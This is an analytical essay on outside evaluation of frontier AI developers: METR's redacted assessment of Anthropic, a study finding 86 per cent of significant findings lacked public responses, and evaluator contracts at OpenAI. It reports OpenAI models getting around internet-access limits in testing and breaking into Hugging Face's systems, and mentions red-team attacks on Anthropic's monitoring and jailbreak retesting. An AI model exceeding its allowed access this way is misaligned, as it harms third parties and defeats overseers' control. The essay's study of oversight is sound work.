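CISA confirmed the flaws in Georgia's voting machines while the researchers' report was still under seal, so the public didn't have to rely on the researchers alone. There is no public sign that any government body has checked METR's hidden evidence in the same way.

Mowshowitz has backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would replace a request with a legal demand, as the High Court's disclosure orders did for the sub-postmasters. It might also make other developers less willing to let evaluators in, if they concluded that inviting METR had led to the subpoena. Congress could avoid that by demanding the same information from every frontier developer, including those that had never invited evaluators.

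### Whether secrecy is worth its price

Anthropic's argument for secrecy is better than most of those that vendors have used against security researchers. Diebold and Sequoia were mainly protecting themselves. If Anthropic's hidden evidence shows which methods are speeding up its research, publishing it could help every other developer use them, including developers that take fewer precautions. Demanding proof of rapid progress would then speed up the progress that critics fear. METR has also had security problems. This year attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

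The same secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the secrecy is needed for safety. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. The overlap was probably very large in the November assessment, because the best evidence that research is accelerating is likely to be a detailed account of how the company does its research.

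Redaction can also make the published evidence misleading. Suppose an evaluator has ten equally strong pieces of evidence and concludes that research is accelerating because six support that conclusion and four contradict it. If the company removes six pieces for good commercial reasons, the four left could all contradict the conclusion or all support it, depending on which six were removed. METR's table of missing evidence gives readers some protection, because they know not to treat the published part as a fair sample, but they still can't check the conclusion.

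So the public has to trust METR's judgement on a difficult question. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Because the evidence is ambiguous, it matters much more that only two groups of experts have seen it. If it had been a single clear measurement, a trustworthy witness could have reported it with little lost.

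*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) made a more general version of this argument six weeks before the assessment appeared. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. An auditor can verify a company's accounts because there are accepted rules for what accounts should contain. But there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make claims about this that are precise enough to confirm or refute. Cotra therefore thinks that talk of auditing is premature, and that standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgements they can't examine. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said in October that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and outsiders can't repeat an analysis without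 seeing the data.

METR's experience suggests that withheld evidence can affect an evaluator's assessment. METR reported in its October review that material Anthropic had kept out of the public version of its risk report made METR think some risks were higher, and the company's monitoring weaker, than that version implied.

Anthropic's comparison to bank supervision supports secrecy only up to a point. Supervisors keep most of what they learn about a bank confidential, and the public accepts this because supervisors can force the bank to act on it. METR has similar secrets to keep but can't force Anthropic to do anything. Its main power is publicity, which each redaction reduces.

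A second evaluator with the same access would help by giving an independent reading of the hidden evidence. Anthropic says it eventually wants several evaluators at its highest level of access. Anthropic could also agree to publish redacted evidence after a fixed period, as researchers do with flaws under coordinated disclosure. Methods that would help a competitor in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year or two later, particularly if progress really has doubled in speed. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but would rather have the redacted report than no report. That seems right for this report, but it is a weaker argument for accepting the same terms next time.

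### Google, Meta and xAI

Much less is known about how the other developers treat invited evaluators. Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot. METR's list of updates includes reviews of models or safety systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, but none that names Google, Meta or xAI as the subject. The list leaves out the pilot, so it isn't complete.

The evaluators' letter links to public posts in which company leaders called for embedded evaluators. The leaders include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, but no one at Meta. These posts commit the companies to very little. Amodei, for Anthropic, and OpenAI made more detailed promises about editorial freedom in September, but both companies were still asking for strict control over publication in early October.

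These companies are hard to compare with Anthropic because there is little on record about them. Counting known redactions would be unfair to Anthropic, since a developer that admits no evaluators has nothing to redact. The public knows about Anthropic's redactions because the company gave METR access and allowed it to report them.

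## Whether AI developers act on outside findings

An evaluator who wins the right to publish a finding still can't make the developer act on it. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and colleagues looked for public responses to three and a half years of evaluations to see how often developers do act. Their study, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), reports that 86 per cent of the serious findings had no adequate public response. It didn't measure the share of problems that developers left unfixed.

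### From 1,120 findings to 154

Casper and colleagues narrowed down the evidence in five steps:

1. They collected 449 reports on frontier models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations.
2. They identified 1,120 distinct findings in these reports.
3. They kept the 211 adverse findings that rested on evidence from tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.
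4. They picked out 179 findings that met criteria for significant risk, which they had set beforehand.
5. They looked for a company response to each of the 179 and found no adequate one for 154.

Using the developers' own frameworks was a good choice, because a company can't easily dismiss a hazard that its own policy treats as serious. The 86 per cent refers to 154 of the 179 significant findings. Those 154 are only 14 per cent of all 1,120 findings, but most of the others gave a developer nothing comparable to fix.

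To count as a response, a measure such as a change to the model, a limit on who could use it or a new safeguard had to be specific and in proportion to the risk. The company also had to document the measure publicly and say explicitly which finding had prompted it. Only 25 findings received such a response.

Casper and colleagues also looked for uptake in public policy and documented it for 40 of the 211 adverse findings. Only one of these cases involved binding action.

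### No response and no public response

The study counts a silent repair the same as no repair, so it measures whether developers publicly account for their actions. Under a similar definition, Apple would have been counted as not responding to the iPhone flaw Denis Tokarev reported until it credited him months later, although customers who had installed the update were already protected from it.

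The two could differ greatly. The study would have reported 86 per cent if developers had repaired 90 of the 179 problems but publicly credited outsiders for only 25 of the repairs. It would have reported the same figure if they had repaired only those 25.

Developers can also have decent reasons for leaving a finding unanswered. They may have concluded that it was wrong or already been replacing the model. If several evaluators reported much the same weakness, one fix could address all their reports, even if the developer credited only one of them. Some of the findings were only a few months old when the study appeared. The definition can also count a finding as addressed when it wasn't, since a company may announce a safeguard and credit the evaluator without solving the problem.

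Casper and colleagues conclude that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. This lack of public evidence is a failing even if developers made most of the repairs. An evaluator who hears nothing doesn't know whether to keep warning people, and other developers don't learn that their own models may have the same weakness. A developer worried that describing a new safeguard would help attackers get around it could still credit the finding and give the date of the repair without explaining how the safeguard works.

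### How to find the silent repairs

Economists who measured patch times could date a repair from the vendor's public release. A model that runs on its developer's computers can change without any announcement, and once the old version is gone nobody can compare the two. Separating silent repairs from inaction would take evidence of several kinds:

| What the developer did | Counted as a response? | What would reveal it |
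|---|---|---|
| Repaired the problem and credited the finding | Yes | The company's announcement |
| Repaired it silently because of the finding | No | A retest, plus dated records inside the company |
| Removed it by accident while retraining the model | No | A retest, with no record of a deliberate repair |
| Examined the finding and rejected it | No | Letters to the evaluator or a record of the decision |
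| Ignored it | No | A retest that still succeeds, with no record of a decision |

Retesting is the easiest part for outsiders, provided they keep their original prompts and settings. If a jailbreak worked in 30 of 100 attempts before an update and in only 3 of 100 after it, chance is very unlikely to explain the drop. But if new variations on the same trick still work in 28 of 100 attempts, the developer has probably blocked the original wording without fixing the underlying weakness. Evaluators would therefore need to keep some variations unpublished for later retests.

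A retest can't show why a problem disappeared. To find out, an embedded evaluator could check the developer's records of when it received the report, who assessed it and when it made the fix. An easier first step would be to ask the evaluators who made the 154 findings whether they got a private reply, though confidentiality agreements would keep some from answering.

The answers would probably vary with the evaluator's relationship to the company. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes evaluation by the developer, by contractors and by independent outsiders. A contractor usually has someone at the company to call, while an independent researcher may have only a general email address. Silent repairs are therefore more likely to follow contractors' findings, and a single percentage for all evaluators would not show this difference.

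### METR's May review and two changes of wording

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show in more detail how a developer responds to criticism. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

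METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so someone who put the chance at 45 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1 per cent. METR also objected that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation, when research could still speed up dramatically if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

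Five of the 16 employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

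METR published its original review together with an updated one, which took into account two revisions it expected Anthropic to make. One would clarify that an employee had not answered the question. The other would add the word "modest" to the report's description of the software improvements, to match the survey. The updated review dropped one significant objection and one minor one, and METR said it would publish another review if the revised report differed in ways that affected its opinion. METR (2026) had followed the same procedure in March for a report on the risk of sabotage by the same model.

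These revisions would make the report more accurate, but they left the survey's main weaknesses in place. Anthropic would have had to run a better survey to fix those. METR recommended one with more participants, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1 per cent. The revisions also wouldn't count as a response under Casper and colleagues' definition, because they changed no model or safeguard.

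Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses that METR found when it attacked the company's internal monitoring system that March, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report.

Other changes are harder to trace to a critic. In April, Anthropic clarified in its safety policy that its threshold for AI-driven research meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. It credited unnamed "readers" with pointing out the ambiguity. METR had sent Anthropic a list of disagreements with the risk report eight days earlier, but nothing public shows that METR was one of those readers. Later that month, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. That could reduce the company's control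 over who examines it, though Anthropic doesn't credit any outsider with the idea in its log of changes.

Anthropic has also publicly corrected itself on a more serious matter. In August it raised its assessment of one risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. The February report had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate the models' answers. An outside tip in April also led Anthropic to confirm that a few contractors had obtained an access key and used models, including one of its most capable, outside their assigned work. Anthropic disclosed this about four months after the tip.

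### From "not yet" to "met"

The August report also said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is the threshold in the company's safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. It gave a central estimate just below two and described that as more likely too high than too low, but also said that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

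The public statement was therefore true of that indicator, but the margin was far smaller than the uncertainty. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

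It looks as if the review forced the announcement, but a fuller timeline makes that much less certain:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 August | METR's staff began work at Anthropic |
| 14 August | Anthropic published its risk report |
| 29 October | METR's staff finished |
| 2 November | Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR published its review and its longer assessment |
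| 9 November | Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called this uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic said it had met the threshold |

The warning to investors appeared in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its preparations for selling shares to the public. It came three days before METR published its review, so publication can't have caused it. But METR could have influenced the warning privately, because it had been working inside the company for 11 weeks and Anthropic had to read the review beforehand to decide what to redact.

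Anthropic had other reasons to act. A company selling shares can get into legal trouble if its prospectus leaves out something important, so Anthropic's lawyers may have wanted the change whatever METR thought. Anthropic and METR were also looking at much of the same internal data. If the data showed research speeding up, they could have reached similar conclusions without either persuading the other.

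The reason Anthropic gave only partly matches METR's. In the filing, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic bases the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and says it did not rely on observations of current models. METR had argued that the models of July might already have crossed the line. Zinner points out that Anthropic could consistently say that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold but the company had, because the first statement concerned a single model and the second the direction of the company's research. METR (2026) had judged in September that Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though doubling the pace requires much less than that.

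METR's estimates don't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the line either. If progress had doubled and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase, as METR guessed, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level, slightly short of two. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true figure could be on either side of the line.

Drafts of the filing or a statement crediting METR could show whether the review made a difference. The review clearly changed what the public knew, because without it outsiders would have had only the August report's more confident wording to compare with the November announcement.

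### Repairs at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has publicly credited government testers with finding flaws that it then repaired. In September 2025 it announced that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites on a user's behalf, and that it had fixed them within one business day. It also said that attacks devised by Britain's AI Security Institute had helped it strengthen its safeguards against biological misuse. The ChatGPT Agent flaws were conventional security holes that engineers could close quickly, so the fixes are a poor guide to how OpenAI would respond to a finding that required it to delay a model.

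In a more serious case, OpenAI's models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into systems run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR investigated the agents' behaviour. OpenAI could hardly have treated the matter as private, since the victim was another company. Letting outsiders investigate was still better than dismissing the problem, though an investigation does not by itself fix it.

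Repairs prompted by outsiders may be almost impossible to trace at Google DeepMind. In a survey of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that the company's paid outside testers chose their own methods and handed over their data and analyses. Google DeepMind's staff rated the severity of the problems and wrote the reports. The company could therefore quickly fix a problem that a tester found without the tester publishing anything. xAI told the institute that it had commissioned outside tests, but didn't name the testers.

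Casper and colleagues drew their 1,120 findings from reports that outsiders had published, so their count also leaves out findings that stay inside a company. Developers that keep their testers' reports private can't add to the 86 per cent, however they respond to those reports.

### What overseers in other industries can demand

Casper and colleagues compared organisations that evaluate AI with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal rules modelled on those industries could make developers respond to risks more consistently. The rules would cover access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply.

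Follow-up mattered in the St. Jude pacemaker case, where it took FDA inspectors to reveal that the company had neglected its own security assessment. An inspector with the same authority over AI developers could learn what happened to most of the 154 findings.

An overseer that can't order repairs can still get answers. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and can only make recommendations, but the Department of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to any it receives. The board then publishes whether it considers each reply acceptable. METR can already publish criticism of an AI developer, but no comparable rule requires the developer to respond.

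Developers could object that food inspectors have agreed limits for bacteria, while nobody has agreed how much deception or hacking ability is too much. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* similarly argued that the science was too young for outside tests to certify a model as safe. This is a strong argument against letting an evaluator's result automatically block a release, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to reply, because a developer that thinks a finding is wrong could say so and explain why. Replying to 179 significant findings over three and a half years would have taken about one reply a week across all the developers.

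## What the record predicts for AI evaluators

Frontier developers mostly decide for themselves how to respond to an outside finding, as the institutions in the earlier cases did until somebody with more power stepped in. In the table below, the repair costs are rough judgements, and the last column lists anyone who could have ordered a repair or stopped the product's use.

| Case | Main answers | Critic invited? | Cost of full repair | Who could compel action |
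|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diebold in California | Dismissal, legal threat; commissioned review by the state | No, then by the state | High | California, which restricted the machines |
| Dominion in Georgia | Repair by the vendor; delay and dismissal by the state | No, but a court allowed the tests | Moderate | Courts and legislature, but neither forced the update |
| Voatz | Dismissal, report to the authorities | No, except its own auditor | High | None evident, though customers could leave |
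| India | Dismissal, arrest, later printers | No | High | Supreme Court |
| Estonia | Dismissal | No | High | None evident |
| New South Wales | Quick repair, dismissal | No | Low | None evident |
| Netherlands | Commissioned review, withdrawal | No | High | Parliament |
| Switzerland, 2019 | Repair, commissioned review | No | High | Federal Chancellery |
| NXP | Legal action | No | High | None evident |
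| Volkswagen | Legal action | No | High | None evident |
| Fiat Chrysler | Quiet repair, then recall | No | High | NHTSA |
| St. Jude | Dismissal, legal action, repair | No, but it had neglected an invited assessment | Moderate | FDA |
| Post Office | Commissioned review, restriction | Yes | High | Courts, years later |
| Microsoft and Naceri | Repair, legal threat | No | Low | None evident |
| OpenAI's agent flaws | Credited repair | Yes | Low | None evident |
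| Anthropic and METR | Restriction of publication | Yes | High | Congress, which hasn't acted |

Owners made cheap repairs even while condemning the critic, but most large, expensive changes came after a court, regulator or parliament got involved. These disputes are famous cases, not a random sample, and the five predictions were drawn from them, so they can't also confirm the predictions. Evidence from AI developers is a better test, though there isn't much of it yet. The confidence given for each prediction is a judgement about the period to the end of 2028.

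### Contracts will restrict recognised evaluators more often than lawsuits will

An owner that has invited someone in can usually use the contract to get what it wants, which is cheaper than a lawsuit and attracts less attention. The Post Office, for example, dismissed Second Sight and didn't need to sue. The closest counterexample is the arrest of Coalfire's testers in Iowa, but the sheriff who arrested them wasn't their client.

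In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, and two of them have published detailed terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory and takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on any further access and may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will see at least one internal-only model, but it can't publish results about such models.

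Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation before reporting it. This rule makes some sense because one engineer can be wrong, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence it is least likely to volunteer.

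Both organisations can tell the public how these limits affected their work, and Transluce will send its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These terms are better than those Second Sight had, but they still restrict publication. No frontier developer is publicly known to have sued an evaluator it invited. A confidence of about 95 per cent seems right, partly because every invitation comes with a contract, which makes the prediction an easy one. The AI Evaluator Forum letter's signatories nevertheless ask for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, so they evidently don't consider the danger negligible.

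### Uninvited and unaffiliated researchers will fare worse

The owners in the table took or threatened legal action only against people they had not invited. Affiliation also helps researchers get permission to test products, which professors received far more often than independent researchers did. In AI, a developer can close the account of someone it doesn't know without explanation, while OpenAI chose four established organisations for its pilot, at least one of which had already worked with it on several studies.

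Some cases don't fit this pattern. Switzerland and New South Wales promptly repaired flaws reported by uninvited academics, while the Post Office dismissed the reviewers it had hired. OpenAI warned Marco Figueroa despite his affiliation with Mozilla. Strangers also keep one advantage, since they can test a public model without signing a confidentiality agreement and publish the full results.

About 90 per cent confidence is reasonable for the predictions about access and the risk of punishment. A lower figure, about 65 per cent, is reasonable for the prediction that developers will ignore strangers' findings more often than those of invited evaluators, because nobody has published response rates for the two groups.

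### Cheap repairs will come quickly, and findings that threaten a release will not

New South Wales removed a faulty script within a day, but Georgia has left a $15 million update uninstalled for years. Under the patching model, this is because the owner gains more from delay or silence as a repair gets more expensive. Fiat Chrysler's quick recall is the main counterexample, but the company had to satisfy a regulator.

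The AI evidence mostly fits the record. OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent and credited the people who found them, while Casper and colleagues found no adequate public response to 86 per cent of significant findings. Employees' warnings may have been handled no better. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI disregarded staff concerns about the security of its models months before those models attacked Hugging Face. By contrast, Anthropic conceded in November that it had met a safety threshold, after saying in August that it had not.

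A rule that looks reasonable could make postponement easier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This is ordinary coordinated disclosure if the fix is a patch. But if the fix is to hold back a model, the company could release the model before the waiting period ends, and the public would read the warning afterwards.

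It seems right to be about 85 per cent confident that developers will make easy repairs faster than difficult ones, and 80 per cent confident that they will usually dispute or postpone findings that threaten a release. Confidence in predictions about credit should be lower, perhaps 60 per cent, because a developer can change a model without telling anyone.

### Engagement will deepen after public failures

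The cases of Iowa's sheriff, Georgia's unlocked election office and the Post Office's wrongful prosecutions show that institutions may not improve soon after a failure. Institutions seem to change when the public can see who was hurt, as with the voting outage in New South Wales.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had an obvious victim. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" after details of the attack became public. He made the promise on 12 September, and OpenAI had signed the four agreements by 16 November. The agreements go well beyond early testing of finished models. METR, for instance, will examine OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results), including checkpoints saved during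 the run.

The access is also much narrower than Altman promised. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired from its safety staff, called the promise an "awkward overpromise". Korbak has an obvious grievance, but he had also been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the attack, and the published terms support his criticism.

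Rivalry could explain some of this just as well as the attack does, since Altman's promise followed a similar one from Anthropic. It seems 80 per cent likely that a serious public failure will bring evaluators more access than they had before. The odds that a company then delivers everything it promised in the first weeks are closer to even.

### Access will last only where a duty or a regulator backs it

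The Post Office kept Second Sight on for as long as it found the firm useful. Swiss Post, by contrast, must keep publishing its code and paying for reported flaws whatever it thinks of its critics. When American agencies got a legal duty to handle reports, they fixed most of the real flaws reported to them.

Outside testing can last without a legal duty to allow it. Many software companies have run bug bounties voluntarily for years, and METR and its predecessor have tested OpenAI's models since 2023. Voluntary arrangements seem to survive when they bring the owner cheap, useful repairs. Access that could slow a product down is a harder test, and Anthropic gave METR that kind of access only this autumn. A legal duty isn't always enough either, since Georgia postponed its own ban on QR codes.

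So the prediction as worded is only about 55 per cent likely to be right. A narrower version is about 75 per cent likely: if no law requires embedded evaluation, then by the end of 2028 at least one large developer will have ended or substantially cut back the embedded evaluation it now promises.

### Where the comparison with security research fails

The heads of several AI companies have publicly asked for evaluators, whereas voting-machine vendors rarely asked for critics. They may want to reassure customers or head off regulation, and some are plainly worried about the technology. Their interest should make open hostility rarer than the security record suggests, but it also draws evaluators towards work that the developer finds useful. Goodfire, the fourth organisation in OpenAI's pilot, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this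 looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Such work could make models safer while giving the public little information.

The six ways of answering a finding also apply poorly to findings of dangerous capabilities, since there may be nothing to patch. The developer may not want to dispute such a finding, because proof that a model is powerful can attract investors. The prediction about disputed findings is therefore more likely to hold for evidence that safeguards fail than for evidence that a model is very capable.

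Dependence on access is a more serious difference. AI evaluators can examine an unreleased model only if the developer lets them, whereas an uninvited team could examine Voatz's app independently of the company's own auditor. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo does embedded evaluation, so it has an interest in this argument, but the argument looks right. If so, OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal models is damaging.

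Finally, redaction is easier to defend in AI than in security, because publishing the evidence might help careless rivals. Cuts to evaluators' reports will probably be larger than the security cases suggest.

### What could change the forecast

The White House has obtained a promise of outside scrutiny but has no means of enforcing it. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, the government's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors. The signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to write these measures into law. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said companies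 should police themselves.

The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December. OpenAI already presents its pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, which suggests that fairly limited access may be enough.

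Government testers could check the auditors that companies choose, but they would also need some independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Testers supervised by officials who favour self-policing may find it harder to publish an awkward result.

Congress could turn the promises into legal duties, but Duball describes it as at an impasse, and Trump opposes federal legislation. A bill that only required an audit would add little to what the six companies have already promised. A bill that let someone other than the developer choose the evaluator, and required developers to answer findings in writing, would be a good reason to revise the predictions about disputed findings and lasting access. A court may act sooner than Congress. OpenAI faces a class action over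 the Hugging Face attack under California's anti-hacking law, a type of law that institutions have often used against researchers. If the case gets far enough that each side must disclose documents, it could reveal more than any invited evaluator is allowed to publish, as the sub-postmasters' lawsuit did.

The European Union has gone further. Developers can use its voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that the Code's second draft already included a separate measure on external evaluation. Under the final version, signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risks. There are exceptions for models similar to ones already judged safe and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. The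 second exception could matter a great deal while so few organisations can do these evaluations.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a way to build up that supply. It grades audits on four levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The best current practice reaches the first level. At the fourth, which isn't yet feasible, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper calls for accredited auditors, an official body to oversee them, and rules to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient one. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would get the unredacted report. That access would have avoided much of the dispute over METR's hidden evidence.

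Several people who wrote the paper work for organisations that might carry out such audits. One proposal would make legal protection conditional on following established best practices. That could put independent researchers at a further disadvantage, because a recognised firm can document its compliance more easily than someone working alone.

Technical methods might reduce the need for trust. Bucknall and colleagues define a privacy problem as an overlap between the information one side wants to keep private and the information the other side needs. The problem is mutual if this happens in both directions. A developer wants to protect its model's weights, while an evaluator wants to protect its test questions, because a developer that saw them could train the model to pass. The evaluator also needs to know that the tested model is the one the public will get.

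In principle, secure hardware could meet all of these needs. The developer would load an encrypted model, and the evaluator would load encrypted questions. The hardware would run the test, release only the scores, and sign a record identifying the exact version of the model. Anyone could later compare that record with the released version. However, the sVote flaw showed that a design error can make this kind of proof unreliable. The method would also work much better for a fixed test than for METR's study of Anthropic, which had no agreed list of questions.

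### Does evaluation help the companies it examines?

Some campaigners against extinction risk think evaluators do more harm than good. In their view, tests make sense only if a bad result stops a model, and usually nobody has the power to stop it, yet the developer can still advertise that outsiders have examined its product. Testing one model at a time also implies that a company may proceed until somebody proves that model is dangerous. These critics think the company should first have to prove a model is safe, and that evaluation draws money and talent away from the campaign for laws that would require this.

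The record supports part of the complaint, as the Post Office's use of Second Sight's first report shows. A clean result can also reassure people more than it should. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and a test catches half of all dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance of danger only to about 11 per cent. The developer's press release might still describe the model only as "independently evaluated".

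Evaluators' ties to the companies make such reassurance harder to trust. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading developers. One lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to a researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says that the appointment came after the investigation ended and that METR takes no funding from frontier developers.

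Defenders of evaluation reply that the burden of proof already lay with the public before evaluators arrived, because companies can generally sell what the law doesn't forbid. Changing this takes evidence and people who know how to test. American drug makers did not have to prove their products safe until 1938 or effective until 1962, and both requirements followed disasters. California's review of voting machines also shows what the same kind of testing can achieve when the official who commissioned it can withdraw approval.

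The reply is convincing about the long run, but it doesn't help much if a developer uses an evaluation to argue that no law is needed. Evaluators acknowledge some of this danger. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. It proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or refute. In Apollo's OpenAI pilot, one such claim is that training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.

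This moves some of the burden back to the company, which has to commit to a claim that an outsider could disprove. It would move much more if the company also had to stop when a claim failed or when the evaluator couldn't get enough access to test it. OpenAI's published terms let evaluators report that they lacked access, but don't require the company to wait until evaluators have it.
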